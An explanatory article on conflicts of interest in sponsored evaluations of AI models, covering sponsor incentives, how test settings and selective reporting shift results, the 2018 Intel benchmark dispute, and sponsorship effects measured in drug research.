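# Conflicts of interest in commissioned evaluations of AI models and in cybersecurity risk reports

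## What is a commissioned evaluation, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

A commissioned evaluation of an AI model is a test or risk assessment that an evaluator carries out at a sponsor's request or expense. AI developers commission such tests before they release a product. Security firms test other companies' models, governments test foreign ones, and charitable foundations pay for some of the other evaluations. The results reach the public as scores, passages in a developer's release documents, or reports on cybersecurity risk. Buyers, journalists and legislators use them to decide which models to trust.

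The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the developers of the most capable models, gives the usual reason for using outside evaluators, which is that they can confirm a developer's safety claims and add independence to its methods. This holds only if the evaluators would report the opposite result just as readily. But many of those who pay for tests, or supply what the tests need, prefer a particular result. Drug research and accounting have dealt with this conflict of interest for decades. The AI field has less experience with it, and Brundage (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts do.

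### How testers examine an AI model

Much testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as several hundred programming problems, with a rule for scoring the answers. They are attractive because anyone can give the same tasks to several models and compare the scores. Red teaming has no fixed list of questions. Testers play the attacker and try any means they can think of to make the model do something it should refuse, such as writing working malware. The outcome therefore depends heavily on their skill and on how long they keep trying. If a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the testers may have stopped too early.

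According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), a large language model, called an LLM judge, often scores answers written in ordinary prose. The evaluator picks the judge and writes its scoring instructions, and the choice of judge may change whether an answer is classed as harmful.

Developers report the tests on a new model in a system card, a document they publish when they release the model. A system card can include outsiders' findings, but the developer writes it.

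Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their numerical parameters (the weights), run them and modify them. Anyone with suitable computers can test such a model without needing permission. Closed models run on servers the developer controls, so a tester needs at least an account, and needs the developer's help for any test that examines the model's internals.

### The four parties

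A commissioned evaluation involves a sponsor, an evaluator, a developer and a reader. The sponsor pays for the work or provides resources such as computing power or access to the model. The evaluator runs the test and writes up the findings. The developer built the model being tested. The reader relies on the report, usually without having paid for it or seen the contract.

Accountants use a similar scheme for assurance work other than financial audits. The international standard for such work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), identifies an engaging party, a practitioner, a responsible party and intended users. It defines an assurance engagement as work that aims to raise the confidence of intended users other than the responsible party. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, applied the scheme to AI audits and noted that a regulator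 or a corporate customer could be both engaging party and user; the user would then choose the evaluator.

At present, outside evaluations typically happen when a leading developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). In both cases the developer sets the terms. The sponsor and the developer are then the same company, and the reader has no say. When a security firm tests a competitor's or an unrelated company's model at its own expense, the sponsor is instead the evaluator, and the developer may learn of the test only from the press.

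It also matters who produced the facts. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes assessors who generate facts by running their own tests from those who analyse existing evidence. An outside reviewer of a developer's own risk report is analysing existing evidence, and even a scrupulous reviewer can miss what the developer left out. The test may also have been developed by someone other than the assessor. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* considers governments, government contractors, grant-funded third parties and AI companies as possible developers.

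### What counts as a conflict of interest

The definition of a conflict of interest that this subject needs comes from medicine. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson set it out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) and restated it in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009). *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one.

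The primary interest of someone evaluating an AI model is an accurate account of what the model does. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are respectable, but they become objectionable when the evaluator gives them more weight than accuracy in a professional decision.

On this definition, a conflict is a situation that creates a risk, whether or not anyone gives way to it. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted the same view in 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. When a gift or a shareholding does distort someone's judgement, the committee and Thompson both treat that as a separate offence, possibly scientific misconduct or bribery. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict is therefore not an accusation, though many professionals hear it as one. Some institutions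 try to avoid offence by writing of "relationships with industry", a phrase that the committee thought hides the risk. The committee also advised against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast implies that no conflict exists until somebody has behaved badly.

Conflicts differ in severity. The committee would first ask how likely undue influence is, which depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. A fee that is minor for a large consultancy may fund a small non-profit for a year. Thompson observes that the more closely a method follows conventional practice, the less room it leaves for improper influence. The same fee therefore creates a worse conflict for a red team that decides what to attack, when to stop and what to call a serious failure than for an evaluator who runs a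 public benchmark with a published answer key. The committee would then weigh the possible harm, including how many people will act on the finding and whether anyone without a conflict reviews it.

### Who stands behind a test

The table lists the usual arrangements and the direction in which each interest could bias findings. Each direction is an inference from what the party sells or wants. Evidence is needed to show whether published findings lean that way.

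| Who stands behind the test | What that party may gain | Direction of the pull |
|---|---|---|
| A developer having its own model tested | Sales, investment, an untroubled release, lighter regulation | Towards reassuring findings on safety and high scores for ability |
| A rival developer testing someone else's model | Customers who switch | Towards poor results for the other model |
| A security vendor testing someone else's model | Demand for the protection it sells | Towards alarming findings, whichever model it tests |
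| A government testing foreign models | Support for its trade, industrial and security policy | Towards finding foreign models inferior or dangerous |
| A philanthropic funder | Attention to the risks it wants to reduce; sometimes the value of a donor's AI shares | Towards alarm about those risks; towards reassurance where shares are at stake |

Critics most often raise the developer's conflict of interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, says that trusting AI companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Hiring an outside evaluator reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers can shop around, evaluators have a reason to be lenient, since leniency wins repeat business. But developers may also welcome alarming findings, because a model that finds software flaws everyone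 else has missed is impressive as well as frightening.

Security vendors have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection and gain when readers worry about threats. Kalkar and colleagues propose rules that guard against bias in both directions, though they do not discuss vendors' reports as such. They would forbid any payment that depends on a favourable result or rises with the number of failures found. The second ban would make little sense if evaluators were only ever too lenient. They would also stop evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they assess, a rule taken from financial auditing, where lucrative side work for a client can make an auditor lenient. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they too have a stake in how this market develops.

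Governments have no product to sell and may need accurate results for their own purchasing, but they also have policies to defend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek while the US and China compete in AI. Buck counts this among the evaluations whose conclusions don't depend on undisclosed private facts, so outsiders can examine the reasoning even if they distrust the sponsor.

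Critics also dispute the neutrality of philanthropic funding. The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of twelve research organisations that promotes independent testing. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) links many of the forum's members to funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the forum's standard allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. If both points are right, the same grant could push an evaluator both to overstate AI risks and to understate them. Links between people and funders establish a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that it changed a particular finding.

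### Interests other than fees

Equity is the most obvious of these. Someone who owns shares in a developer loses money when a bad report lowers their value. This conflict comes up often because, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) explain in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, some of the people with the skills to test advanced models used to work for the companies that make them, and former staff usually cannot sell their shares until some time has passed. A tester may therefore still own shares they would rather sell in the company under test. Shares in a competitor would instead give the tester a financial reason to favor a bad report.

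The prospect of future contracts is a less visible source of conflict. An evaluator may receive a fixed fee whatever the finding and still hope to be hired again next year. Koivula and Tlaie worry about assessors who depend on regular work from a single AI company, and about those who later take jobs at the firms they assessed, as regulators sometimes do. Bak-Coleman illustrates such conflicts with an extreme, satirical case. A man leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He has all these ties to the company even though no developer has paid him a fee. The story describes no real evaluator, but each of its events is fairly ordinary in a small field.

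Free computing power and access to models are closer to gifts, which the giver can withdraw. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats this as central. Its definition of independent evaluation requires freedom from undue influence by both the developer and whoever supplies the infrastructure. It distinguishes a philanthropic grant, which the evaluator controls for the funded period, from a company's computing credits, which the company can withdraw. Among the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the method, which counts freedom from the supplier as a component of independence. Even so, the paper describes a plausible mechanism, in which evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill feel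 pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody threatens them.

Refusing a developer's money does not remove the conflict of interest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the auditing organisation AVERI takes no cash from leading AI companies or their executives. An auditor with this policy still needs a developer to give it access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally, but also gives one evaluator access like that of an employee. Such access lets an evaluator examine the risks far better, but also gives it something to lose. The harm from losing it would vary between evaluators. Buck, whose organisation Redwood Research reviews developers' safety work, writes that falling out with developers would be unwelcome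 but would not threaten Redwood's existence.

Political and ideological commitments are the hardest interests to classify. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine both leave them out of their lists of secondary interests. Both focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, without claiming that it corrupts more. Kalkar and colleagues count these commitments as conflicts, pointing to evaluators and laboratory staff who share social circles and ideas about which AI risks matter. They concede that disclosure and recusal help much less with such conflicts than with shareholdings. An evaluator who believes that AI may cause a catastrophe will probably regard that belief as part of the primary interest, because it is a reason to test carefully. A sceptic may think it gives the evaluator a reason to find danger. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have convictions and ask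 only that these not decide the finding in advance.

### Conflict, influence and error

Sponsored research raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether a conflict of interest exists, whether it changed the result, and whether the result is wrong. Each needs different evidence. Contracts, share registers and employment histories can show that a conflict exists. To show that it changed the result, researchers need to know what the evaluator would have reported without it. This is nearly impossible for a single report unless drafts or letters become available, so researchers usually compare many sponsored studies with similar unsponsored ones. An average difference between the two groups is called a sponsorship effect, but it does not show which individual studies the money affected. To find out whether a result is wrong, someone has to repeat the test or check the result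 against better evidence.

Whether an evaluator has a conflict of interest, whether that interest shaped the report, and whether the report is accurate are separate questions. Brown, who applied the accountants' roles to AI audits, writes for BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms and has lobbied for regulators to use the standard that sets out those roles. This is a clear conflict of interest, but readers can confirm that Brown's description of the roles matches the text of the standard. If a developer publishes only the benchmarks on which its model does well, its interest has shaped the report even though every score is correct. A university group with no outside ties can publish a false score because its answer key contains mistakes.

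Researchers with conflicts of interest sometimes reply that critics should judge the work, not the funding. The National Academies committee answered that most people who depend on a professional judgement cannot assess it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. It added that many decisions are close calls, in which readers have to trust the person who made them. The researchers' argument is stronger in some parts of AI testing than in medicine. If an evaluator runs a public benchmark on an open-weight model and publishes the settings, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test. But when a private red team tests a closed model, readers have little besides the sponsor's account.

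Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of its model GPT-5.5 that year. OpenAI reported that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity method of misusing the model for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, could not properly test the final version, so it could not establish whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI had an obvious interest in reporting that they did, though nothing in the article suggests that this interest changed the red-teamers' findings.

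## How can a sponsor change a finding without falsifying data?

A sponsor seldom needs invented data to get a favourable result, because an evaluation involves many legitimate decisions and many of them affect the result. Drawing on almost 25 years of editing for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, Smith (2005) concluded in *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* that drug companies get the results they want by asking the "right" questions. He considered falsifying data crude by comparison, and thought reviewers might notice it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of how beliefs spread between scientists and policymakers. In the model, a propagandist who shares only the convenient results of genuine research often misleads the public more than one who pays for slanted studies.

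### Before the test begins

A sponsor can influence a finding by choosing whom to hire, because evaluators use different methods and some methods are more likely to produce results the sponsor will like. The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner use the term "industrial selection" for funding researchers whose methods already tend to produce results the funder likes. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), they argue from medical history and a formal model that such funding can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it. A developer hoping for a safety report with few problems could similarly choose a red team that runs automated attacks over one known for patient manual work, even though either team would report its findings honestly.

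A sponsor can also change a finding by choosing which question to study. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% dealt with lack of exercise and only 10% with highly processed food. Even if every project were sound, the overall picture would be misleading. In AI security, a firm that sells protection benefits more from asking whether an attacker can get a model to write malware, because a persistent attacker often can. The model's developer benefits more from asking whether the model gives attackers anything they couldn't already find elsewhere. Both questions are reasonable, but the same model could look dangerous on the first and harmless on the second.

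A sponsor can also deliberately choose an unfair comparator, the rival product or condition against which the evaluator measures the tested one. Smith lists several ways a drug company can do this. It can test its drug against a treatment known to be inferior, or against too low a dose of a good one. It can also give the competitor's drug at too high a dose, which makes its own look less toxic. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose as the comparator. Trials of antipsychotic drugs are a well-known case of sponsors' comparisons favouring their own products. In AI testing, the closest equivalent to a wrong dose is running a rival model in an old version, with an unsuitable prompt or with too little time to finish.

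### Settings, effort and scoring

Settings that seem routine can change a score by more than the gap between competing models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks by running commands on a computer. Anthropic kept the model and tasks the same and varied only how much memory and processing power each task could use. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with the most generous of six set-ups than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, they let the model succeed with methods that need more memory or processing power, so the benchmark was measuring something slightly different. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 percentage points unless the set-ups are documented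 and match. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the resource limits in version 4.0.

The effort put into testing matters even more when the question is what a model could do if misused. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this partly by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the institute let them process 50 million tokens (fragments of text) per task instead of 2.5 million. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A developer that stops early can therefore truthfully report that its model failed at the dangerous tasks. A security vendor with the opposite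 interest can continue testing until the model succeeds and leave out how long it took.

Once the runs are finished, the evaluator still has to choose an outcome measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview repeatedly on the same 500 programming problems. It solved 34.4% of them on an average single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The lowest figure should matter most to a customer who needs reliable software, but the highest is often more relevant to misuse, since an attacker can usually try again.

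### Reporting the best of several runs

Scores also vary by chance, so a sponsor can choose among them. Suppose a model's score follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) around its true average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The evaluator performs ten equivalent, independent runs and reports the highest score.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a single run lands less than z standard deviations above the average. The highest of ten runs lands below that level only if all ten do, which has probability Φ(z)¹⁰. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest score, 10φ(z)Φ(z)⁹, where φ is the bell curve itself. The average of the highest score is then

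∫ z · 10φ(z)Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54 standard deviations.

With a standard deviation of 2 points, reporting the highest of ten runs adds about 3.1 points to the score. The median of the highest score gives a quick check without calculus. It is the level at which Φ(z)¹⁰ equals one half, so Φ(z) is about 0.933 and z is about 1.5, or about 3 points. The first few runs add the most. Reporting the best of three runs adds 1.7 points, and reporting the best of a hundred adds 5.

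Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model and supporting software ten times without changing anything, so the formula can be checked against their results. The standard deviations reached 1.8 points, and the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The set-up with the largest standard deviation averaged 22.3% and its best run scored 25.2%, a gain of 2.9 points where the formula predicts 2.8. Another set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.0, gained only 1.0 point against a predicted 1.5. A standard deviation of 2 points is thus a little high for a benchmark of 500 problems, though scores on a smaller benchmark would normally vary more.

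The calculation assumes that the runs differ only by luck. If a developer tests ten variants of a model and some are better than others, part of the gain is real. Running the winning variant again separates luck from quality, because the luck does not carry over and the score tends to fall to that variant's true average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined this kind of selection among variants on a public ranking of chatbots.

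### Hiring several evaluators and showing one

A sponsor can select among evaluators in the same way. Suppose that half of 1,000 models are safe and that each evaluator is right 80% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. A single evaluator clears 400 of the 500 safe models and wrongly clears 100 of the 500 unsafe ones. Of the 500 models with a favourable report, 400 are safe, so a model with one such report is 80% likely to be safe.

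Now the sponsor of each model hires three evaluators and shows the reader one favourable report if it has any. A safe model fails to get one only if all three evaluators err, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.008. An unsafe model fails to get one only if all three are right, which has probability 0.8³, or 0.512. So 496 safe models and 244 unsafe ones reach the reader with a favourable report. In general, with n evaluators,

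P(safe, given the favourable report) = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) / [(1 − 0.2ⁿ) + (1 − 0.8ⁿ)].

| Evaluators hired | Safe models with a favourable report | Unsafe models with a favourable report | Chance that a model with such a report is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 3 | 496 | 244 | 67% |
| 10 | 500 | 446 | 53% |

If a sponsor can draw on ten evaluators and publishes only a favourable report, readers learn almost nothing from it, even though its author was honest and no less accurate than usual. This is true whether the sponsor commissions all ten at once or one at a time until a verdict is favourable, because in both cases readers see a favourable report whenever at least one of the ten evaluators would have written one.

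The result depends on the evaluators making their mistakes independently. If they all use the same benchmark and share its blind spots, hiring more of them gives an unsafe model fewer extra chances to pass, and the figure stays closer to 80%. The result also depends on the other reports staying private, either because the sponsor can veto publication or because no outsider knows the tests took place. A reader who saw all three reports, one favourable and two unfavourable, would put the chance that the model is safe at only 20%.

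In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) used a game to model a researcher who wants approval for a treatment and can use private information to choose the subjects, decide who receives the treatment, or report only some outcomes. In a laboratory experiment based on their model, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*, people played both the researcher, who could manipulate the sample, and the person judging the results. Those playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted and always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample, but those judging the results departed significantly from the theory.

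### Wording and timing

A sponsor can also put a favourable slant on the summary, which is all that many readers see. Bero (2018), in *Meta-research matters*, defines "spin" as reporting that distorts the interpretation of results and makes findings look more favourable than they are. Smith's example is reporting the relative reduction in risk when the absolute reduction is less impressive. If a new safeguard lowers a model's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1%, its developer can correctly say either that it halved the rate or that it prevented one harmful answer per hundred responses, but only the first claim is likely to make headlines.

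A sponsor usually also controls when results are published. Results released with a product reach buyers before anyone else has had time to test it, and later corrections get less attention. The choice of settings, the headline and the timing all played a part in a 2018 dispute over a computer processor.

### Intel's processor benchmark

That October, Intel announced the Core i9-9900K and promoted it as the best gaming processor in the world. On 8 October Principled Technologies, a company that sells testing and marketing services, published a comparison of eight processors on 19 games. Intel had commissioned the comparison, as the report disclosed. One gaming site reported in a headline that Intel's chip was up to 50% faster than its closest rival, AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X. According to HotHardware's *Flawed Benchmark Update Shows Pricey Intel Core i9-9900K Much Closer To AMD*, reviewers with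 their own samples could not publish results until 19 October, so customers deciding whether to pre-order had only one official source of figures.

Critics soon objected to the test settings. Principled Technologies had switched the AMD chip to Game Mode, which Tom's Hardware's *Principled Technologies Releases Updated Test Results* explained had turned an eight-core processor into a four-core one. The testers had also used the cooler that came with the AMD chip but fitted more capable coolers to the Intel chips. TechSpot's *Commissioning Misleading Core i9-9900K Benchmarks* added that they had filled all four memory slots, although Ryzen chips run better with two modules. It also criticized the image settings, because using a powerful graphics card at modest quality exaggerates differences between processors. Principled Technologies had chosen those settings to test processors rather than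 graphics cards. That is a fair aim in a processor test, but the results are a poor guide to what a player would notice.

TechSpot then ran its own tests. It withheld its results for the new chip and compared an older Intel processor, the i7-8700K, with the AMD one in three games. Intel's lead was 8% in *Assassin's Creed: Origins*, compared with 36% in the commissioned test. It was 14% instead of 26% in *Far Cry 5*, and 4% instead of 29% in *Ashes of the Singularity*. TechSpot changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each setting mattered. For *Ashes*, it also followed a written instruction on image quality that Principled Technologies later changed.

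TechSpot's accusation that the testers had loaded the faster memory profile only on Intel's machines looks weaker in hindsight. Bill Catchings, a co-founder of the testing company, replied in a statement that they had used the equivalent profile on AMD's. The revised report lists nearly identical memory timings for both and adds the step missing from the original instructions.

Catchings said the testers had used Game Mode on every AMD chip for consistency, because it had improved results on AMD's larger Threadripper processors. On 12 October, four days after the original report, Catchings (2018) released results for the 2700X in its default setting, Creator Mode, and apologised in *New Results Posted for Gaming Processors Testing* for not having tried both modes. The figures below come from the revised version of Principled Technologies' *PC gaming processor study* (2018). The last row is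 a simple average using one main result per game.

| Game | Intel's lead, AMD chip in Game Mode | Intel's lead, AMD chip in Creator Mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Ashes of the Singularity* | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| *Gears of War 4* | 46.4% | 24.9% |
| *Forza Motorsport 7* | 34.9% | 14.2% |
| *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* | 49.5% | 48.4% |
| *War Thunder* | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Average of all 19 games | 23.5% | 15.6% |

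A single setting thus accounted for about a third of Intel's average lead. Intel's processor still won every game, and the company repeated its claim to have the best gaming processor. But buyers deciding whether to pay much more for it also needed to know how much faster it was. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the retest used the same AMD cooler, but thought this might have had only a slight effect.

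No public evidence shows that Intel asked for Game Mode. Catchings denied any dishonesty, said Intel had asked for as level a playing field as possible, and noted that his company also worked for AMD. HotHardware saw no ill intent either. But if the error had switched off half of Intel's own processor, someone at Intel would probably have found the numbers odd and asked for a check before publication. A sponsor has little reason to recheck a competitor's disappointing results. Outsiders found the problem within days because the report described its settings in a way that even TechSpot called very transparent.

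### Bias that nobody intends

Everyone involved in the processor case may have meant well. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested a related idea, that people who have taken a client's side cannot simply stop favoring the client when someone asks for their honest opinion.

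The first used 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounting treatment was acceptable. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved 29% of the treatments, compared with 21% for the others. This difference was statistically significant. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

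For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure set by a panel of professors. At that point they had nothing to gain from pleasing a client. The professors' figure was $14 million, but sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Sellers' agents said their role had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents said theirs had lowered them by about $0.1 million, far less than the actual gaps of $3.6 million and $4.2 million from the professors' figure.

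How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business from the client. A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent the same fixed fee and varied how well agent and client knew each other. The gap appeared again ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness had no significant effect. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed their own biased estimates. If so, threats of punishment will do little to reduce the bias, because people cannot correct it if they don't recognise how large it is.

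It is uncertain how much of this carries over to professional evaluators. The people in the second and third experiments were mostly in their twenties, with no professional training, no colleague to review their work and no reputation at stake. The researchers had also told them to act for one side, which an auditor or an AI evaluator is not supposed to do. A $3 bonus may be too small to persuade anyone to rethink a valuation. The experiment with real auditors avoids some of these problems, but its cases were hypothetical and its effect was modest. Those auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

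The bias could be smaller in real engagements, because firms have review procedures, or larger, because the relationship lasts for years and involves far more money. Role-play can't show which. The lack of a pay effect is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, because the second experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions and the sums were a few dollars. The experiments do show that people can lean towards a client without a financial reason, and can badly underestimate how much they do. An AI model evaluator's sincere belief in its own objectivity is therefore poor evidence that its judgement calls were neutral.

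## How much does sponsorship shift results in drug and tobacco research?

Medicine has the best measurements of the sponsorship effect. Companies and independent researchers test many of the same treatments in similar ways, and most trial reports name the funder, so the two groups are easy to compare. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017). The review draws on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

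### The average gap

The reviewers measured the gap with risk ratios. A risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that such results were 1.27 times as common among sponsored studies as among other studies. The confidence interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, there may be no difference.

| Feature compared | Papers pooled | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
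|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Blinding is satisfactory | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 implies that 63 or 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. If sponsorship explained the whole gap, it would account for 0.27/1.27 of the favourable results in sponsored studies, or about one in five. The other four would have been favourable anyway, so sponsorship alone is a poor reason to dismiss a study. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms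 is wide enough to allow for a large bias in either direction.

Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, how many patients dropped out, or whether the report left out planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. A careful reader using these checks would therefore trust the sponsored studies at least as much as the others. The checks probably miss the cause of the gap because they cover how well a trial answered its question, but not whether the question was fair or whether the company has other trials that it never published.

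### How each maker's drug can beat the others

Unfair questions are easiest to see when rival companies test the same products. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) studied the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. They replaced the drugs' names with "Drug A" and "Drug B" and removed the doses. Two physicians who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians agreed on every winner, and the sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30 trials. If each trial had been a coin toss between the sponsor's drug and its rival, the sponsor's drug would win 27 or more times in about one of every 240,000 sets of 30 trials.

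The paper's title describes a circle in which each of three drugs beats the next, which is impossible on a single measure. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants. In the pooled results, olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine did, and risperidone did better than quetiapine. Some of the sponsors' favourable findings were therefore correct, but a reader of the abstracts could not have told which.

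Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that could have helped the sponsor, and found many in the choice of dose. Studies from the mid-1990s had put the best dose of risperidone at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and had found more movement disorders but no extra benefit at higher doses. Several trials still allowed up to 12 milligrams. Others set the minimum at 4, so doctors couldn't go lower for patients who had side effects. Risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its trials. Trials comparing olanzapine with other drugs often capped it at 15 milligrams, which excluded its most effective dose, 20 milligrams.

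The choice of patients could matter as much. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared it with newer drugs, so some of the patients may already have tried it without success. Few reports mentioned excluding them. Including many such patients puts the older drug at a disadvantage, even if the trial is otherwise well run. Short trials also disadvantage drugs that doctors must introduce slowly, because the rival drug reaches its full dose first.

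Some sponsors also set targets that were easy to meet. A company can try to show that its drug is "non-inferior", meaning no worse than the rival by more than a chosen margin. In two of the trials, the drug could count as non-inferior with just over 60% of the rival's effect. Some reports omitted unfavourable results or mentioned them only in a short sentence at the end of the results section.

Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative, since only repeating a trial without the suspect feature could show whether that feature had changed the outcome. They thought most of the features were subtle and saw no attempt to mislead. Among other remedies, they proposed that the company running a trial ask its competitor to suggest the dose for the competitor's drug.

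### The same drugs under different sponsors

The figures so far don't show whether sponsors change the results or only choose which drugs to test. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated the two by examining trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the drug company Wyeth funded trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

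Oostrom applied the same idea to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The calculation for a single pair is simple. In trials of paroxetine against a placebo with the manufacturer's involvement, 47% of patients on the drug improved by the standard measure, compared with 31% on the placebo. In trials without it, the figures were 25% and 23%. The sponsorship effect for this pair is

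(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points.

To combine all the pairs, Oostrom estimated the equation

y = α + βS + Xγ + G + ε.

Here y is how well a drug did in a trial relative to the placebo or, if there was none, the least effective treatment. S is 1 if the drug's maker or marketer sponsored the trial and 0 otherwise, and β is the effect of sponsorship. G is a separate baseline for each drug in each pairing, so the equation compares a drug's results only across trials that tested it against the same alternative. X adjusts for the rating scale and the period of publication, α is a constant and ε is chance variation.

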